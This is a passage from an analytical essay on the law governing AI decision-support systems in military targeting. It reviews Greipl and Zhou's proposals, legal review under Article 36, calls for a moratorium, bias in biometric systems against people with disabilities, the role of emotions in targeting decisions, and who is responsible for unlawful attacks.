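If using a different weapon or attacking at a different time would spare the three neighbours, the attacker must do so where feasible, even if their deaths would not be excessive. Zhou and Greipl see real promise for AI here, as it could search public sources for signs that civilians are present or recommend the means of attack that would harm the fewest of them. They also want armies to invest in AI built to protect civilians. In every case, users should be able to check the output against data from another source.

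How much a check helps depends on what information it adds. Wolf distinguishes a "plausibility test", in which a person looks at some of the program's data and asks whether the result seems right, from a check that uses information the program has not used. The reported check on Lavender's output, that the target was male, is the second kind only if the program had not already taken sex into account. The table shows the results of applying two possible checks separately to the invented population, assuming that all the fighters are men, that half the wrongly flagged civilians are women or girls, and that the second source makes its errors independently of the program.

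| Check on the 5,900 flags | Fighters left | Civilians left | Share of fighters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| The person is male | 950 | 2,475 | 28% |
| A second source, also right 95% of the time | about 900 | about 250 | 78% |

The second source removes most of the errors but also about 50 fighters, and more than one in five of the people who remain are still civilians. These results depend on the second source being independent, which it would not be if it relied on the same outdated record.

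Checks take time and staff, and Article 57 requires only what is "feasible". Wolf takes this to mean what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. On his reading, an army must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, including slower operations and missed targets. Halving the errors protects more civilians when two in ten flagged people are civilians than when one in 100 is, so the same check could be compulsory for one system and optional for another.

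This reading is open to abuse if armies can count delays they caused themselves. Britain has tested ASGARD, a system whose makers say it cuts the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. In the Iran war, US forces reportedly used Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Human Rights Watch, which describes both cases, argues that a party cannot excuse failing to take precautions by citing time pressure that its own choice to use AI created.

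That seems right for attacks planned in advance. The United States and Israel chose the day their war with Iran began, and the school at Minab was a fixed building, so nothing the enemy did that morning prevented a longer check. It is less convincing when a rocket crew is about to fire, because the enemy then controls the timing, and an army that needed an hour to verify the target could not protect its own people.

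### Legal review and the other proposals

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the states that have joined it to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Zhou and Greipl consider it critical that this legal review cover AI DSS that are part of a weapon or that people will use with one. For all other AI DSS that contribute to decisions on force, they write only that states "should consider" a review, at least as policy or good practice, which leaves open whether the law already requires one.

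Mimran and Dahan, who are more sympathetic to the military, go further on this point. They count the Gospel, Lavender and similar tools as new means of warfare that a state should review under Article 36. Because Israel has not joined the Protocol and lawyers dispute whether the article binds it as customary law, Mimran and Dahan also cite the UN Human Rights Committee's view that states should conduct such reviews to protect the right to life. In their review, a state would first check whether the technology is specifically banned, then whether it conflicts with general prohibitions, and finally whether it satisfies the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience where no treaty applies.

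At the stage of general prohibitions, they conclude that the Gospel and Fire Factory, a program that calculates ammunition and schedules strikes, do not directly break any rule because the programs only support decisions. Almost any advisory program would pass review under that reasoning. Zhou and Greipl have a better idea of what reviewers should examine, which includes how users behave and the pressure to decide faster, as well as the technology. A reviewer could, for instance, give officers a list with planted errors and a realistic deadline, and count how many errors they catch.

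Viveros Álvarez doubts that reviews will be enough, since some systems keep changing as they receive new data and armies already test them in the field. She still wants states to review these systems as rigorously as they review weapons. Zhou and Greipl say armies may need to restrict systems that continue to learn in use.

Their other proposals also concern how armies use the tools. Like the joint report, they favour limiting the tasks that armies give to AI and allowing time to question its outputs. They advise particular caution with predictions and recommended courses of action. The only outright ban they name is on AI decision support in nuclear command and control.

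### Stricter and more permissive positions

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Zhou and Greipl. Wolf cites them in a footnote on how people expect armies to use such systems. Viveros Álvarez lists their post as further reading, Human Rights Watch cites the joint report instead, and Mimran and Dahan wrote four months before the post appeared. The disagreements have to be inferred from works that address the same questions.

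Viveros Álvarez opposes any reliance on AI to identify, select and engage targets. She argues that the systems will always make mistakes, and that even a low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians because the systems produce targets so quickly. She is right about scale, since an army would make five times as many mistaken attacks if software halved its share of mistaken targets but it attacked ten times as many targets. Mimran and Dahan report that in 2021 the Gospel produced 200 target options within seconds, work that would have occupied many analysts for weeks.

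Her argument is weaker against an army that uses AI to examine a fixed list more carefully. Human analysts make mistakes too, and Wolf sees no inherent reason why a method that uses AI must flag more civilians than one that doesn't. If it flags fewer and the number of attacks stays the same, refusing to use AI would lead to more civilian deaths. Zhou and Greipl's position allows for this, which is a point in its favour.

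Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states ensure, among other things, that the systems are predictable and explainable and that their speed and scale stay within what users can mentally handle. How much the moratorium would prohibit depends on what "basis" means. If the word covers only decisions in which nobody independently assesses the target, Zhou and Greipl already regard those decisions as unacceptable. If it covers any decision to which AI contributed, the moratorium would stop most current uses of Maven. The explainability condition could also make the moratorium permanent for deep-learning systems, unless a usable account of the evidence counts as an explanation.

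The best argument for a moratorium is Human Rights Watch's contention that armies are fielding these systems faster than testing can establish how they behave, and an attacker who cannot foresee a tool's effects cannot take proper precautions with it. Zhou and Greipl's measures leave each state to judge its own software, usually in secret. Outsiders could monitor a common halt more easily, provided states agreed on what it covered, but that agreement looks unlikely. Mimran observes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* that states currently prefer pursuing their own interests to a shared framework.

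The more permissive view is that the software does nothing legally new. Wolf quotes Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar and former US Air Force lawyer, who notes that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. Schmitt's point is correct for a single target. But Klonowska's survey for the Lieber Institute includes the reply that treating AI as just a replacement for an analyst can lead people to assume that the choice of tool doesn't matter. Speed changes how many targets reach the reviewers, and therefore how long they can spend on each one.

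There is some evidence that people still use their own judgement when AI advises them. In experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because participants trusted their own senses. The researchers warn against assuming that the same would hold on a real battlefield. An officer reviewing a name from a database cannot see the person, so the result gives little reassurance about systems like Lavender.

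Mimran and Dahan base their defence of the Israeli procedures on the human checks that follow the software's first step. Staff in a "target room" review its proposals and sometimes reject them. The Israeli military has also said publicly that the Gospel shows analysts the information behind its recommendations. But Mimran and Dahan say the reported twenty-second checks would be alarming if true, and concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. They want the separate approval to be required in every case.

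They largely agree with Zhou and Greipl on the principle. A target room would satisfy the demand that AI inform human judgement without replacing it if its members had their own information and could reject a proposal. The Israeli military's records of review times and rejections would be the best evidence of whether its target room met that demand.

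## Her own essays on how people and AI systems decide together

Even a well-run target room only checks attacks that an army is already considering. Greipl argues that governments have preferred to pay for faster and more precise targeting, and she wants them to invest more in other ways of protecting civilians. She made this case in a 2023 article in *The Military Law and the Law of War Review* and summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare* (2024), a post for Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog.

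Greipl proposes uses for AI from training to the aftermath of an attack. Simulations could prepare soldiers to fight in populated cities, with software controlling the enemy forces. Planners could use AI to map hospitals, power plants and water sources and how they depend on one another, since a strike that cuts power to a pumping station can leave a hospital without water. During the fighting, AI could analyse how civilians move around the city or warn that some are fleeing. Afterwards, it could help an army compare casualty data with its tactics and learn which precautions worked.

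These are possibilities, and the post reports no trial in which such a tool reduced civilian deaths. Greipl expects AI to analyse civilians' patterns of life more effectively than human analysts do, but Stewart and Hinds pointed out that no computer can shorten the time those patterns take to appear. Some of the tools could also help an attacker. An attacker could use a map of which hospitals depend on which power station to identify the station whose loss would do the most harm, and systems like Lavender reportedly use data on people's movements to find targets. Reviews after attacks seem the safest place to begin because nobody has to act on the output within minutes. But they require an army willing to record the harm it causes, and after Barisha the US military rejected Barakat's claim.

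### "Better or worse" than humans

People often ask Greipl whether AI might comply with IHL better than humans do. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Articles of War, June 2024), she objects that the question treats people and machines as rivals and assumes that a system is acceptable if it passes a standard that IHL sets for humans. The introduction to *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded* (ICRC, September 2024) still described whether humans or machines make better decisions as a key question.

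Greipl first argues that people and AI systems are never separate, because people design, program, operate and maintain the systems. How well a system works also depends on the task, the surroundings, how long it has been running and what its users understand about it. A vehicle detector that helps a rested analyst search open desert may mislead a tired one searching a crowded town. Calling the detector "better than a human" leaves out most of what affects its performance.

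Greipl thinks engineers cannot make an AI system neutral by removing its bias, because people supply the data, build the system and interpret its output, and they bring their society's biases to each task. This is a good argument against promises of neutrality, but technical work can still help a good deal. Engineers can run a program on thousands of images and measure how often it errs for each group of people, which is much harder to do with an officer. Greipl's later proposals on biometrics include this kind of monitoring.

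Finally, Greipl criticises words such as "learning", "memory" and "autonomy" for suggesting that a program has a mind. They may help engineers, but a lawyer who writes that a weapon "complies with" IHL implies that it reasons about a rule, when it calculates probabilities. The word "prediction" obscures that the output about one person comes from the past behaviour of others. Greipl quotes with approval the statement that autonomous weapons remain "merely computer programs, written by human beings". That goes too far in the other direction. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rule by which the trained system flags a particular car, and her own article on criminal responsibility recognised that learning can take a system's behaviour beyond its programming.

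Instead of asking who is better, she would ask how human decision-makers who work with AI can best uphold IHL.

This keeps the law as the measure but applies it to people and software together. An invented example shows why the difference matters. An officer working alone misidentifies 15 of 100 buildings, and a program misidentifies 10. A careful officer who sees the program's answers might correct six of its errors and wrongly overrule two correct answers, leaving six mistakes. Another officer might correct three errors and wrongly overrule ten correct answers, leaving 17 mistakes, more than either the officer or the program would have made alone. The program's accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases. Researchers at the Asser Institute, an international law institute in The Hague, likewise warn in *Rhetoric and regulation* that the usual measures of speed and accuracy can create misleading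 expectations.

Greipl rejects the "better or worse" comparison, and it is a poor way to judge a machine in isolation. But an army considering the program still has to ask whether its officers make fewer mistakes with it than without it. Greipl does not say how well people and software together would have to perform, or what an army should do if a system protects civilians overall but endangers one group more.

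### The ideal commander

In her doctoral thesis, Greipl argues that the picture of people and AI systems as rivals comes from an ideal decision-maker whom IHL experts tacitly imagine. She calls this figure "the Human". In an interview with the Geneva Graduate Institute, she described him as rational, autonomous and marked by a "gentlemanly masculinity", brave enough for combat and restrained enough to fight honourably. He uses technology as a mere tool. Greipl draws on critical posthumanism, whose proponents argue that the Enlightenment's supposedly universal human being was really a masculine, rational ideal. They want to rethink that figure without abolishing it. She reads IHL as a set of stories that its experts tell and contest.

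She applied the argument to decision support in *Deciding with AI Systems* (Articles of War, August 2025). If a good legal decision is one free of emotion and bias, a supposedly objective machine seems better suited to decide than any officer, and every technical improvement seems to leave less for people to do. Greipl thinks armies are eager to believe this and that technology companies have a financial interest in encouraging them.

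She proposes instead to study how people and systems shape each other. People shape a system when they choose to fund it over another and when developers turn assumptions about threats into code. The system then influences its users, often without their noticing, as a smartwatch does when it suggests rest. Control therefore covers the system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use.

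Shiri Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University, has some evidence for the second half of this claim. According to the abstracts in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), she examined investigations of four American and Israeli operations in which aerial images were central to mistaken attacks on civilians. The images were informative, but they had blind spots that viewers often could not see, and viewers could misread them to fit what they already believed. Because all four operations went wrong, this evidence doesn't show how often such images prevent mistakes.

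Greipl's account of the ideal commander is less well supported. IHL requires commanders to be reasonable, and a reasonable person may be frightened or grieving. Vestner, a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024) that the ICRC's commentary on proportionality appeals to good faith and common sense, neither of which requires a person to be unemotional. A law can also set a higher standard than most people meet without being wrong about what people are like. Greipl acknowledges that IHL rarely states these assumptions, and attributes them to the experts who interpret it.

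The essay will become a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, *International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. Its editor, Kubo Mačák, expected publication in 2026 when he introduced the project in Articles of War's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák, July 2026) still called the book forthcoming, and it had apparently not appeared by early December.

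### When the law acquires numbers

Greipl worries most that legal reasoning may drift towards optimisation and speed while the words of the treaties stay the same. Vestner predicts a similar change but is much calmer about it. He argues that armies using software will have to turn vague legal terms into numbers, because software needs precise instructions. He thinks a standard of statistical certainty will probably replace that of the reasonable commander. He expects commanders to adopt the new standard even when they decide without AI, because it is simpler for an army to use one set of definitions.

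Vestner discusses the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. He suggests that an army could define the absence of doubt as 80 per cent certainty that the person is not a civilian. If the certainty scores were accurate and every target only just met that threshold, an army that attacked 100 people would expect 20 of them to be civilians. He also says that the threshold must be at least 50 per cent, but a commander who is 51 per cent sure still has a doubt.

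Someone has to decide that one mistake in five is tolerable, and expressing that decision as a number does not make it objective. As Greipl wrote in her Asser Institute abstract, AI will not bring objectivity to international humanitarian law "where objectivity is not already present".

Vestner's approach does have the advantage that a state must write down how much doubt it accepts, so allies or legal reviewers can dispute the threshold if they can see it. They can't easily examine a commander's private sense of certainty. Greipl's fear of unnoticed change is therefore most convincing for numbers buried in software. The Pentagon had written its casualty cut-off values into doctrine and was later able to remove them. Neither author shows that the wider change in legal reasoning has already happened.

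Vestner accepts that a more numerical law may leave less room for emotion and instinct. He denies that this in itself makes targeting less humane, since armies can build protections for human dignity into the process.

### A gait that looks like a threat

Greipl's clearest example of a hidden assumption concerns disability. Suppose an army uses cameras to analyse how people walk and flag possible enemies. A civilian with a prosthetic leg moves differently from the people in the training data, so the software marks him as a potential threat. If the officer who reads the output also finds his walk suspicious, the officer's error matches the software's and nobody notices either. Automation bias makes a correction even less likely.

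She develops the point in *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It*, an October 2025 Articles of War post on biometrics, the automated recognition of individuals from features of their bodies or behaviour. Hand scanners are designed for palms of a certain size, and voice recognition is designed for unimpeded speech. A system may fail to register a person whose hands or speech differ, or may match them with low confidence. An army might then exclude that person from targeted aid or early warnings, or mistake them for an enemy. The post builds on one of her journal articles. According to Zwanenburg, Kajander and colleagues (2025) in *Introduction to Symposium on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics*, she argues in that article that armed forces already overlook civilians with disabilities when they apply the rules on attack.

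Greipl treats identifying people and inferring hostility from their movement as one task here. A failed match means only that the system has not identified someone, and it becomes dangerous when a soldier treats that unknown person as hostile. Software that infers hostility from movement has a different problem, which better data may not fix. More recordings of people with prosthetic legs would help a system recognise them, but would not establish that anyone's way of walking reveals an intention to fight.

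Her remedies suit the recognition task better. She recommends that developers design systems together with people with disabilities, record how the data breaks down by disability, age and gender, and let a system use a second identifier when the first is unreliable. She lists gait as one alternative, but it would not help the man in her example. She also wants armies to run drills with ambiguous readings, revise their doctrine and set aside money for adapted equipment. She recognises that collecting such sensitive personal data creates risks to privacy and safety.

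The post gives no error rates, so it cannot show how large the problem is in any military system. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, partly supported her in a keynote in Tallinn that month. *Report on the Conference on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics* (Kajander, Zwanenburg and Myshina, 2026) records his view that such systems are often less accurate in practice than advertised, and that bias could lead to violations of IHL. But he thought that AI could make biometrics more reliable by combining several bodily features, and that it mostly amplifies existing legal problems instead of creating new ones.

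### Emotions

Emotions can mislead an officer, whose unease about the way a man walks may be prejudice, but they can also save the man's life if the officer is uneasy about killing him. Greipl defended a place for emotions in IHL at the Asser Institute's conference in October 2023, and again in April 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, an essay for the blog Opinio Juris.

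In the conference abstract, Greipl draws on psychology and cognitive science to argue that emotions are crucial to rational decisions and the basis of moral reasoning. She is responding to some lawyers' hope that machines without emotions would apply the law neutrally. She places legal decisions in war on a scale from "strongly objective" to "strongly subjective", according to how much moral judgement they need. She argues that armies should use AI only for the strongly objective ones and that people must keep authority over the rest, partly because those decisions also determine how IHL will develop.

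Wilson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI, war and inhumanity*. A law lecturer at the University of the West of Scotland, she argues that empathy and caution restrain violence, and that decisions to kill ought to be difficult. She admits that emotions also lead to revenge and calculated cruelty, but replies that opaque AI systems are arguably no more predictable than people. That is a reason to distrust the systems, but it doesn't reduce the danger from angry soldiers.

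Wilson wants to confine AI to being a tool in human service, but Greipl thinks the word "tool" hides how such systems change the people who use them. She also no longer defends emotions quite as Wilson does. In 2023 she wrote that people should most fear military decisions made without emotions. In the 2025 interview about her thesis, she considered it irrelevant whether emotions are good or bad compared with supposedly emotionless machines, and wanted to examine how people and systems affect each other.

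In the 2023 abstract, she also proposes AI systems that "nurture, shape, and channel" particular emotions in decision-makers, and in the August 2025 essay she mentions research on non-invasive systems that make people more aware of their emotions and help manage them. A warning that a commander is exhausted or enraged could protect civilians. But an army would decide which emotions its system encouraged, and it might prefer a calm pilot to a hesitant one. Greipl's argument that no technology is neutral applies to these systems too, and she does not say in either text who should decide what a commander ought to feel.

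### Who answers for an attack

If control extends from investment to use, many people may contribute to an unlawful attack. They could include the official who bought the system, the engineer who labelled its data, the analyst who did not correct an old record and the commander who approved the strike. Greipl does not say in her essays how to divide responsibility among them. Her article on criminal responsibility covers the much simpler case of a soldier who sets out to kill.

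The problem is smaller for states. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so the victims' claim against the state need not depend on which soldier made the mistake. Wobma and colleagues report that the legal scholar Marco Roscini argues that the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL also covers how states design, test and acquire military AI. His reading fits Greipl's account because it attaches duties to the early choices that she says matter, though it does not by itself settle what a private company owes.

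To hold individuals responsible, Wilson relies on existing command structures and shared responsibility, which could extend to designers and programmers as well as the officer who ordered the system's use. But an engineer at a private company is outside the chain of command, and someone who labelled images three years earlier would usually know nothing about the attack.

Many people influence what a commander believes, but the duty to verify the target stays with the planners and the commander. Others can have their own duties, such as keeping records up to date or disclosing failed tests. A commander might say that the system shaped his belief without his noticing, and if Greipl is right about how such systems work, this will sometimes be true. She does not say whether a court should accept it as an excuse.

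The same difficulty affects the principle she defended with Zhou, that AI may inform human judgement but must not replace it. Ten months before their post, she had already proposed in her Asser Institute abstract to ask how to preserve human judgement instead of human control, and had looked for ways AI could support people without replacing them. The thesis helps explain why the principle is hard to satisfy. A system can leave the formal decision to an officer and still influence what that officer regards as a threat.

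The post relies on safeguards at the moment of decision, such as time to question an output and data from another source. The later essay, *Deciding with AI Systems*, considers such measures useful but probably insufficient, because assumptions enter the process long before anyone reads a recommendation. The two positions are compatible if an army has to make independent judgement possible, through the systems it buys and the training it gives, rather than assume it. In her interview, Greipl instead speaks of faith in human moral capacities, an ideal she concedes may be aspirational. This ideal gives an army little guidance on how to tell whether a particular officer is still exercising judgement.

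Her rule about "strongly objective" decisions is harder to reconcile with the later work. If neither people nor technology can be neutral, it is unclear which decisions qualify. On a scale, some decisions can still be more objective than others. Calculating how far a bomb's fragments will fly involves fewer value judgements than deciding who looks dangerous. But the abstract does not specify where on the scale armies should stop using AI. An army following the rule would need to know, for example, whether it permits software to analyse the way people walk, which requires a judgement about what counts as a normal gait as well as measurement.
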